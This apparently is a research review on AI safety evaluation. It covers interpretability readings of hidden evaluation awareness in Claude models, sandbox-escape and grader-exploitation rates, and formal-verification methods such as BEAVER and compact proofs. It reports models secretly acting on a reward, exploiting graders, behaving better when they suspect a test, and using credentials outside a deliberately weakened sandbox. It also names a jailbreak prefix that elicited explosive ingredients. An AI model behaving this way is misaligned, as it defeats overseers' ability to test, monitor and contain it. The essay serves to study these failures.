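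To test whether such hidden reasoning affects behaviour in a simpler case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA descriptions, converted the change into activations, and added it at a single token of the prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change of the same kind, which suggests that it had been acting on the reward. This is a toy example, though, and the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

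Digital Applied (2026), a blog's guide to the Mythos 5 system card, reports estimates that the model had hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments that are especially easy to cheat, and that it was actively exploiting the grader in 6% of episodes. The awareness reportedly affected how the model presented its work, for instance by making it hedge more, but not the code itself.

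Nanda thinks monitoring written reasoning offers easier gains than interpretability. Reading the reasoning takes little compute and works when the model writes down what matters, but it wouldn't have revealed the reward in the odd-number test. White-box checks are most valuable in cases like this, but they can't replace reading the reasoning. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so examining a 5,000-token answer in full would take about 2.5 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and many production audits involve longer ones.

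### How often does a model suspect a test?

The researchers also used an NLA to measure evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They collected transcripts from seven alignment evaluations and nine ability evaluations. From each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens in the model's responses and had another model read the NLA's descriptions of them. If any of the 50 descriptions treated the situation as a test, they counted Opus 4.6 as aware in that transcript.

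This rule could easily produce false alarms. If each description had an independent 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, the rule would count about 39% of transcripts as aware. The researchers therefore also tried it on ordinary use, where it flagged only 2 of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.

It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the research, puts the rate at 26% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

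Nobody can directly observe a model's awareness of being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure of it changed as expected. They altered the activations to strengthen or weaken a pattern associated with being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

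The measure is better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model suspects a test. On the blackmail evaluation, it detected awareness of being tested less often than the model mentioned it in writing, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage. If a thought shows up at 10 tokens in a 5,000-token answer, a random sample of 50 has about a 10% chance of including any of them. Failing to detect awareness in a single transcript is therefore weak evidence that it was absent.

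### Does suspecting a test change what the model does?

The experiments on Opus 4.6 measured changes in the model's awareness of being tested but didn't measure changes in misconduct, so they don't show how it would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test.

The question became more pressing with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated.

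Anthropic also checked whether the model suspected a test without saying so. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses the system card's results to criticise Anthropic for hardly estimating the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

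The complaint is fair, because the same score is compatible with very different risks. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 1% of all transcripts, every one of them among the other 57%. If, without the awareness, the 43% would have had the same rate of misconduct as the rest, the rate in ordinary use would be about 1.8%. If awareness alone prevented misconduct in all of the 43%, the rate would be 44%. The second possibility is far-fetched, but the score alone can't exclude it.

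*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a direct test of the effect by an outsider with no access to the model's internals. The task was designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut, and Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

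This is evidence that knowing about a test can make Fable 5.2 behave better. peralice calls the work very tentative, because it took only a couple of days and the comparison uses a single environment. The added line was also much more obvious than the cues in a normal evaluation. Still, the comparison is the kind of measurement cheema wanted, and it required only a change to the prompt.

It also raises a question about one of Anthropic's most encouraging results. The company put its models in a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) that it had deliberately weakened. It then gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. The table shows the escape rates that Help Net Security reported alongside the awareness scores that cheema quoted.

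| Model | Audit transcripts where awareness was linked to a choice | Scenarios where the model used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 might escape less often because it is better behaved or because it recognises that it is being tested. Opus 5.5 is some evidence against the second explanation, since it escaped almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2 but had about the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1. However, the awareness scores come from a different set of tests, and a weakened sandbox might be unusually easy to recognise as a test. Suppressing the awareness during the sandbox test and counting the escapes again would be more informative.

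### What did Anthropic do with the evidence?

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's assessment that Fable 5 posed a very low alignment risk. By the release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Internal checks may have helped the company understand those incidents, but it didn't cite the checks as the reason for the new rating.

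The findings seem to have made Anthropic trust its other evidence less. In its 2026 risk report, the company considers it possible that models recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, which would make behavioural tests weaker evidence of alignment (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). It raises the same concern about monitoring, because models may also understand how they are being watched. Findings of hidden awareness are one reason to take these possibilities seriously. Interpretability is useful here, even though it makes a developer less confident that a model is safe.

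Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security lists interpretability among the evidence Anthropic used, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, tentatively agrees with the rating. But it is hard to tell how much of the support for it comes from internal checks, because nobody knows how often they would catch a naturally occurring fault in a model like this one.

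Anthropic ran the internal checks in all of these cases on its own models. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. But testing a model's behaviour doesn't verify Anthropic's reading of its activations. To verify that, outsiders would need access to the activations, or at least to enough of the readings to judge whether they support Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic has released its NLA training code, along with trained NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can look for errors in the method without that access.

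## What can be proved about a trained language model?

A proof about a model leaves less room for disagreement than an interpretation of its activations, because anyone with the weights can rerun the calculation behind the proof. Researchers have calculated guaranteed limits on how often models with up to 70 billion parameters break simple rules when they answer particular prompts. They have also proved minimum accuracies for tiny transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) over every possible input. None of these proofs shows what objective a model has learned.

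### How much do clean trials show?

Random sampling gives the weakest guarantee. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 conversations at random and finds no harmful output. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful outputs is below about 0.1%. That could still mean up to about 10,000 harmful outputs in 10 million similar conversations. The true rate might be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that. Lowering the limit to one in 10 million would take about 30 million clean trials.

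*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval. It splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, which raises the upper limit here to 0.12%. The lower limit is zero whenever the tester sees no harm, so the tester can't tell from a clean run whether the model never fails or fails very rarely.

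The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent draws from the same mix of conversations as real use. If users invent an attack that the testers didn't try, or the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the 0.1% figure doesn't apply.

### Adding up the possible answers

Sampling shows a tester only a few of the answers a model could give. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate how probable the answers are instead. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. BEAVER, their program, uses this to explore the tree of possible answers to one prompt:

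1. It starts with an empty answer, which has a probability of 1.
2. It picks the most probable answer, finished or unfinished, that it hasn't yet dealt with.
3. If that answer is unfinished, it runs the model once to get the probability of each next token, and adds all the longer answers to its list.
4. If the answer is finished, a fixed program called an oracle decides whether it breaks the rule. BEAVER adds its probability to the safe total or the harmful total.
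5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every answer left on the list has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or until it has used up its budget.

Suppose BEAVER has shown that 60% of the probability belongs to safe answers and 30% to harmful ones, and hasn't explored the other 10%. The probability of harm must then be between 30%, if all the unexplored answers are safe, and 40%, if they are all harmful. If BEAVER explores another 6 percentage points and finds 5 safe and 1 harmful, the range narrows to between 31% and 35%.

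These limits are *sound bounds*, meaning the true value is guaranteed to lie within them if the stated assumptions hold. They don't have the 5% risk of error that comes with the limit from 3,000 clean trials, and they are valid no matter when BEAVER stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up model that answers requests with computer commands. A user asks it to list the files in a directory, and the rule forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or touch the password file. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has found safe answers with a total probability of 58% and one harmful answer, which deletes the home directories, with a probability of 9%. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore between 9% and 42%.

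Wadhwa and colleagues prove that picking the most probable unfinished answer first reaches any given tolerance in the fewest runs of the model. They also put an upper limit on the number of runs. At any length, fewer than 1,000 unfinished answers can each have a probability above 0.001, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If answers stop at 32 tokens, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 runs to reach that tolerance, however large the vocabulary.

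### What BEAVER found in five models

The researchers tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters against three rules:

- The model must not output any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a company's emails. Answers could be up to 16 tokens long.
- The model must not complete C or C++ code in a way that an automated detector flags as insecure. Answers could be up to 32 tokens long.
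- The model must not write text that Detoxify, a small classifier, scores as toxic. Answers could again be up to 32 tokens long.

The researchers used 300 prompts for each rule, with added instructions designed to make the model break it. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that the probability of a violation was above 10%, and safe if BEAVER proved it was 10% or less. The first two columns of figures show the average limits on this probability.

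| Model | Leaked email address | Toxic text | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3–48.7% | 9–32% | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4–47.3% | 68–97% | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7–53.0% | 61–99.6% | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.4–53.4% | 21–43% | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7–49.0% | 76–98% | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The limits for email addresses are tight because the answers are short and a few of them account for most of the probability. The limits for toxic text are wide because there are many more ways to continue a sentence, but they still show that Gemma-3-12B usually produced toxic text under these prompts.

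On average, BEAVER ran the model 19 times per prompt for email addresses, 538 times for toxic text and 1,139 times for code. Each of the longer tasks took about two minutes per prompt with 32 prompts running at once, and all 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes on one H100 graphics processor (two processors for the 70-billion-parameter model). Greater precision requires many more runs. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the undecided prompts from 176 to 99, but raised the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126.

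Wadhwa and colleagues also compared BEAVER with a program that samples answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. For toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter as many model runs. For code, it proved only 1.2 times as many. For email addresses, the two programs reached nearly the same conclusions, though sampling needed about 13 times as many runs.

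### Why is safety harder to prove than risk?

BEAVER can prove a prompt risky by finding harmful answers with a combined probability above 10%, but to prove it safe, it has to find safe answers with a combined probability of at least 90%. This is difficult when a model can say the same harmless thing in many ways. In another experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, decided to refuse a request for toxic text in 301 cases. BEAVER could prove the answer safe in only one of them, because the model had so many ways to phrase a refusal that most fell below the tolerance.

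A verdict of "safe" also guarantees little, since a 10% chance of harm would allow a million harmful answers in 10 million uses of the prompt. BEAVER can set an upper limit below 10%, but its settings in these experiments restricted how far below. To save memory, it dropped very improbable tokens and counted their probability as unexplored. This probability averaged about 2% for code and toxic text, so the average upper limit on harm could not fall below that. A tester who drew 3,000 answers to the same prompt and found none harmful could claim a tighter limit of 0.1%, although with only 95% confidence, which is a weaker guarantee than BEAVER's.

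The proof also assumes that the model's probabilities are fixed numbers. In practice, they varied slightly between runs on the same hardware setup, and repeating the verification changed the verdict on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts, probably those close to a threshold. The published bounds are therefore exact only for the probabilities computed in that particular run.

Each bound covers one prompt. To cover a wider range, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from thousands of combinations of requests and adversarial instructions, then applied the Clopper-Pearson calculation to the number of risky ones. With 95% confidence, for every model, at least 42% of the combinations in the email task are risky. For toxic text, this minimum ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. The guarantee at this level is again statistical. Because undecided prompts count as not risky,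 the calculation can't show that most of the combinations are safe.

BEAVER can also test a safeguard that relies on reading a model's written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues examined cases in which a model had drafted code in its reasoning and the detector had found no problem in the draft. The final answer was provably risky in 22% of these cases for one reasoning model and 49% for another. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line. The final answers didn't contradict the drafts, but someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

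### Searching for rare harm

Exploring the most probable answers first is a poor way to find a harmful answer that the model gives once in a million times, so Nazeri and colleagues use the model's activations to guide the search. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to a prompt and compute the difference between the two groups' average activations, which gives a direction associated with harmful answers. Their program then explores the tree of possible answers, favouring those that are fairly probable and whose activations point in that direction. Whenever it finds a harmful answer, it adds that answer's probability to a running total.

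That total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm, because the harmful answers found so far can't be more probable in total than all harmful answers. If the direction is a bad guide to harm, the program would find fewer harmful answers and the bound would be weaker but still true. This is a good use for interpretability methods that nobody fully trusts, since they affect only where the program searches.

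In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. They allowed each method 1,000 tokens of output and had the model choose among its ten most likely tokens at each step. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its interval for the probability of one ran from zero to about 5%. The guided search proved that this probability was at least 0.0000425%, or about 1 in 2.4 million. If people sent the prompt 10 million times, the model would give at least four harmful answers on average.

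With a similar prompt and Microsoft's Phi-4, the lower bound was only about 1 in 44 trillion, while sampling gave an upper bound of 26%. Both bounds are valid, but they are too far apart to give a useful estimate of how often Phi-4 gives a harmful answer. The search found examples that sampling would almost certainly have missed. Some began with "IAA", an improbable string that led the model to list the ingredients. A developer could use such examples in further training. Each experiment took about an hour on one H100, including repetitions with different settings.

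The guided search by Nazeri and colleagues can never prove a prompt safe, because it sets no upper limit on the chance of harm. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of it and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. For toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, their version proved 20 prompts risky and BEAVER proved 47. But the comparison counted only prompts with more than a 10% chance of harm, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events. A developer could reasonably use BEAVER to measure common failures and the guided search to find rare ones.

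### Replacing the model with something simpler

Another approach is to translate the model into a mathematical object that existing methods can analyse. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, use a *weighted automaton*, which has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads a string. Each move has a weight. The automaton multiplies the weights along each path through its states, then adds the results to give the string a value, such as its probability. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for checking properties of these automata and for testing whether two are equivalent.

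Agarwal and colleagues start with a transformer that has a single layer. Its attention mechanism takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens:

$$\frac{\sum_i v_i\, e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}}$$

Here, $v_i$ is the information from token $i$, and $q \cdot k_i$ measures how relevant that token is to the current one. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, can compute the same average by tracking the two sums. But $q$ comes from the last token, so the network has to know that token before it starts reading. The construction therefore reproduces one attention calculation and does not fully translate the transformer.

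The second step doesn't depend on how the network works inside. The researchers build a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending, and fill in the network's output for every combination. If the table's structure is simple enough, they can construct an automaton that gives exactly the same outputs as the network for strings up to a chosen length. Otherwise they construct an approximate automaton, whose error depends on how much of the table's structure they leave out.

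The table is far too large for a real language model. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 22.5 billion two-token beginnings, and the number grows exponentially with length. Agarwal and colleagues say this growth has kept them from implementing the method on real transformers. They also propose a test of whether samples from a model are consistent with a known automaton, but the number of samples it needs grows almost as fast as the number of possible strings. So far the work offers a possible route to verification but hasn't established anything about a released model.

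### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

BEAVER does not use any information about how a model produces its probabilities. For a small enough model, understanding this process can make a proof much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention layer and started from different random weights. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could run each model on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

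That is already a proof, but a very long one. To shorten it, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models solve the problem. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that gets the most. A number's position in the list hardly matters.

| Proof | What it uses about the model | Calculations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
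| Cubic | Its division into separate paths, and the unimportance of order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler lists, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on lists that mix them. The researchers then have to check combinations of only three numbers instead of four. The sub-cubic proof reduces the checking further by treating all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assuming the worst about them, since attention gives them so little weight.

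The proved accuracy falls because the explanation is incomplete, and a proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points, and ten unexplained parts of the network can each shift the lead by up to 1 point. If the shifts are random, they will usually add up to about 3 points or less, and the correct answer will still win. But the proof has to allow for all ten shifts going against the correct answer, which would reverse the lead. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the model's components separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost no accuracy.

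They consider this the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. A network with many layers has many more places where small unexplained errors could combine, and there may be no short explanation of why they usually don't.

Here the formal proof uses an explanation of the model from interpretability, and also tests that explanation. The proved accuracy tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of a model's mechanism, since a good one should give a strong guarantee from a short calculation. This test is stricter than asking whether a description of a feature sounds right, because a mistaken explanation of one of these transformers would give a weak guarantee.

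Later work has applied the method to transformers that do modular addition (like adding hours on a clock) and more general operations of the same kind. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the bottleneck for larger models is that people have written these proofs by hand, and suggests basing them on crosscoders, which are relatives of the sparse autoencoder. A general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof would save a lot of work, because researchers could apply it to any model that has a crosscoder. Unexplained errors would still be a problem, since the proof would have to assume the worst about whatever the crosscoder failed to capture.

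### How much does worst-case difficulty matter?

A more general obstacle comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Most of the results concern networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The problem is to determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. As *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes, Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this kind of problem is NP-complete. A proposed bad input is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one, or rules one out, in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

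The difficulty comes from the number of ways the units can switch on and off. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains that if you guess which units are on, the rest is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently. But 50 units have about a million billion on-off combinations. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a network with no ReLUs, only additions and multiplications by fixed weights, is easy to verify because there is nothing to guess.

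Verification remains hard even when a network's depth or width is small. It is hard for networks with two layers, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks that are only four units wide but can have many layers.

These results make it unlikely that any efficient method works on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3)$ and the rule covers only values of $x$ between −1 and 1. Then $x+3$ is always between 2 and 4, so the unit is always on and there is nothing to guess. If simple calculations like this settle 40 of the 50 units, only 1,024 on/off combinations remain.

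How often this happens in practice is an empirical question. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) says that even problems in a harder class than NP can have easy instances. But it also describes Soltanalian's finding that small random changes to every weight don't make exact verification easy, so hard cases may not be limited to a few specially constructed networks.

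A verifier can avoid much of the difficulty if it is allowed to leave some cases undecided, as BEAVER does with some prompts. BEAVER also avoids the ReLU problem because it runs the model on specific inputs instead of reasoning about a whole range of them. This is why it can handle models with 70 billion parameters, and also why its bounds apply only to the prompts tested.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes a similar point about programs that filter a model's outputs. For some policies, no filter can allow every acceptable output and block every unacceptable one if outputs can be of any length. A filter can still be sound, meaning that it never lets an unacceptable output through, but it must then also block infinitely many acceptable ones. Soundness alone doesn't make a filter useful, because a filter that blocks everything is sound. If outputs have a fixed maximum length,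 a perfect filter is possible in principle. The paper compares this with proving that a particular operating-system kernel is correct, which researchers can do even though no procedure can decide correctness for every possible program.

### Outputs and objectives

All of these proofs are about outputs. BEAVER's bounds depend only on the probabilities a model gives to its answers, so two models with the same probabilities on a prompt get the same bounds, even if one learned to be correct and the other to sound confident. The proof covers every answer to that prompt, which no number of behavioural tests can do. But a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could still get an excellent result on prompts that look like tests.

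Compact proofs use an account of the model's internals, such as how it finds the largest number, but the theorems they prove are only about accuracy. To prove that a model has a particular objective, researchers would first have to define exactly what it means for a network to have one and show that the property they defined is the one people care about.

A proof that a model follows a rule on every possible input would make the objective less important, because no hidden reason could lead the model to break that rule. Gross and colleagues could prove results about every input because their task had only 16.8 million possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has about 500 billion billion possible four-token prompts.

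## Can a formal specification express what preference training was meant to teach?

Researchers can prove limits on how often a model leaks any of 3,294 listed email addresses because a program can compare each answer with the list. No program can check in the same way whether an answer is helpful or honest, which is partly why developers train on preferences. Developers can write exact specifications for some of what they want, especially for the code a model produces, but nobody has a specification for the rest. Where exact specifications exist, language models can now write enormous proofs that they hold.

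### Formalising "never give harmful advice"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, which could come from any developer's guidelines. People can often apply this rule to a particular answer. But to prove that a model obeys it, a researcher has to replace "harmful" with a criterion that a program can evaluate, and each replacement loses some of the word's meaning.

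The researcher could use a detector. Let $D(x,y)$ be 1 if the detector flags answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. The specification is that $D(x,y)=0$ for every prompt and every answer the model might give. BEAVER's rules about toxic text and insecure code also relied on detectors. A proof of this specification would establish only that the detector never flags the model's answers. The answer "Take four of the blue tablets instead of one" could kill someone but contains nothing a detector would recognise. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a measure which tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once developers optimise a system to satisfy it.

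A specification about outcomes is closer to what the rule means:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid y, s) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no answer}, s) \le \varepsilon$$

Here, $s$ is the situation of the person asking, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable increase in risk. Suppose someone asks what to take for a headache. Aspirin is reasonable advice for most adults but dangerous for someone with a bleeding disorder. If the inequality has to hold for every $s$, the chatbot can't recommend aspirin to anyone who hasn't described their medical history. If it only has to hold on average, it allows advice that seriously injures a few people. Someone also has to decide how long to wait for harm to appear. Even then, calculating the probabilities requires a detailed model of medicine and of what people do with advice.

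A narrower rule would forbid advice that the model *believes* to be harmful. The verifier would then need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs, which InstructGPT's developers lacked when they wanted to measure honesty. Interpretability might eventually provide one, but the proof would be no more reliable than the interpretation. The rule would also allow harmful advice whenever the model didn't foresee the harm.

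The researcher could instead take the specification from the preference data, by requiring the reward model's score to stay above some threshold. This specification is exact because the reward model is a program. But a proof would verify that the model learned what training rewarded, even if the developer intended something else. If the reward model favours confident answers over correct ones, for example, the proof might show little more than that the answers sound confident.

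Finally, the rule could be stricter than necessary, for example "give no advice about medicine, law or money". A model that obeyed it would avoid many harms, but it would refuse the headache question and many other requests that preference training was supposed to make it good at answering.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 1 relies on the intuitions and preferences of human judges, roughly as ordinary preference training does. Level 2 relies on natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets, roughly as constitutional training does. Level 3 includes hand-written formal rules for limited properties. Every training method needs some target, so the difficulty of specifying what people want isn't limited to proofs. But a verifier needs a definition of harm to check an answer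 for it, while a human labeler can judge the answer without one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want safety-critical AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a proof that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

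A developer could run the verifier on a finished model to check the result of preference training. BEAVER's sound bounds are a small example, although BEAVER needs no world model because its rules concern only the model's outputs. The developer could instead use the verifier as a gatekeeper that checks each output before it takes effect. The system's safety would then not depend on the model's training, at least for the harms that the specification covers. The guarantee would hold even if nobody could interpret the model or knew how its developers had trained it.

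Training would still determine how useful the system was. Suppose a gatekeeper approves 2% of one model's plans and 60% of a better-trained model's. Both systems are equally safe by the specification, but the first gets little done.

The world model would do part of the labeler's job. A labeler who compares two answers about a drug has to guess at their consequences, which a good world model would calculate. The specification would define success, as the comparisons do in preference training. If people write the specification separately, a preference-trained model's failures to meet it can reveal a flaw in the training. But a specification learned from the same comparisons can contain the same ambiguities.

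A more radical option is to replace the neural network itself. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which an automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote the algorithm it found as Python code. The researchers then proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. Anyone who wants the guarantee can run the code instead of the network. This works because everyone agrees on what addition is. Even if a tool could extract a chatbot's algorithm for giving advice, researchers would still need a specification of good advice to check it against.

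### Can a proof cover the physical world?

These guarantees depend on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a proof covers $n$ steps, and the world model has a probability of at most $\delta$ of being wrong at each step, the system should satisfy the specification in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\delta)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if $\delta$ is one in 10,000, but only 37% if it is one in 1,000. $\delta$ can't be derived from the proof and has to be estimated from evidence about the world.

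Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models for the most serious threats. Engineers formally checked the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, researchers would need to predict its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a chatbot's developer doesn't know who will eventually read an answer, or in what context. The critics also point out that users have no easy way to tell whether the chatbot they reach over the internet is the one that the proof describes.

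Proponents reply that many useful specifications are much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. This is a good answer for those devices, since comparing a sequence with a list is far easier than simulating a body. The reply doesn't help with the chatbot, because every narrower version of the rule about harmful advice left out something important.

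They also propose that, instead of predicting what people will do, the world model could list a range of possible human behaviour, and the specification would have to hold for all of it. A wider range makes the guarantee safer but lets fewer useful outputs pass. For example, a chatbot can't recommend aspirin if the range includes someone who swallows the whole packet.

Another of their replies is that an AI system could be dangerous in the most worrying ways only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, so accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because a system can be dangerous with only one plan that works, but a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. The system's world model might also be unreadable to the people who need to check it.

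Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. That is an advantage over a developer's unstated belief that its tests resemble ordinary use, but an explicit assumption can still be false. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that he likes formal verification and favours a portfolio of approaches, but that many papers substantially over-claim.

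### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme's goals were to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

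In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded a dedicated team to develop the machine learning for this. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He therefore thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive by default, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

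The programme's current thesis, Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), explains what replaced the plan. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. Ammann, who directs the programme, now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, so she has shifted the focus to making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown that formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by testers. By May, ARIA had committed all the funding for tools but not all of it for applications. The programme ends in late 2027.

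Most of this work no longer checks language models. A verified firewall, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025, could limit the damage from a badly trained model but wouldn't reveal what the model had learned. The programme also still depends partly on training. Ammann writes that the amount of help it can get from AI agents depends on how aligned and reliable they are, even though its methods don't require blind trust in them.

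### Language models that write proofs

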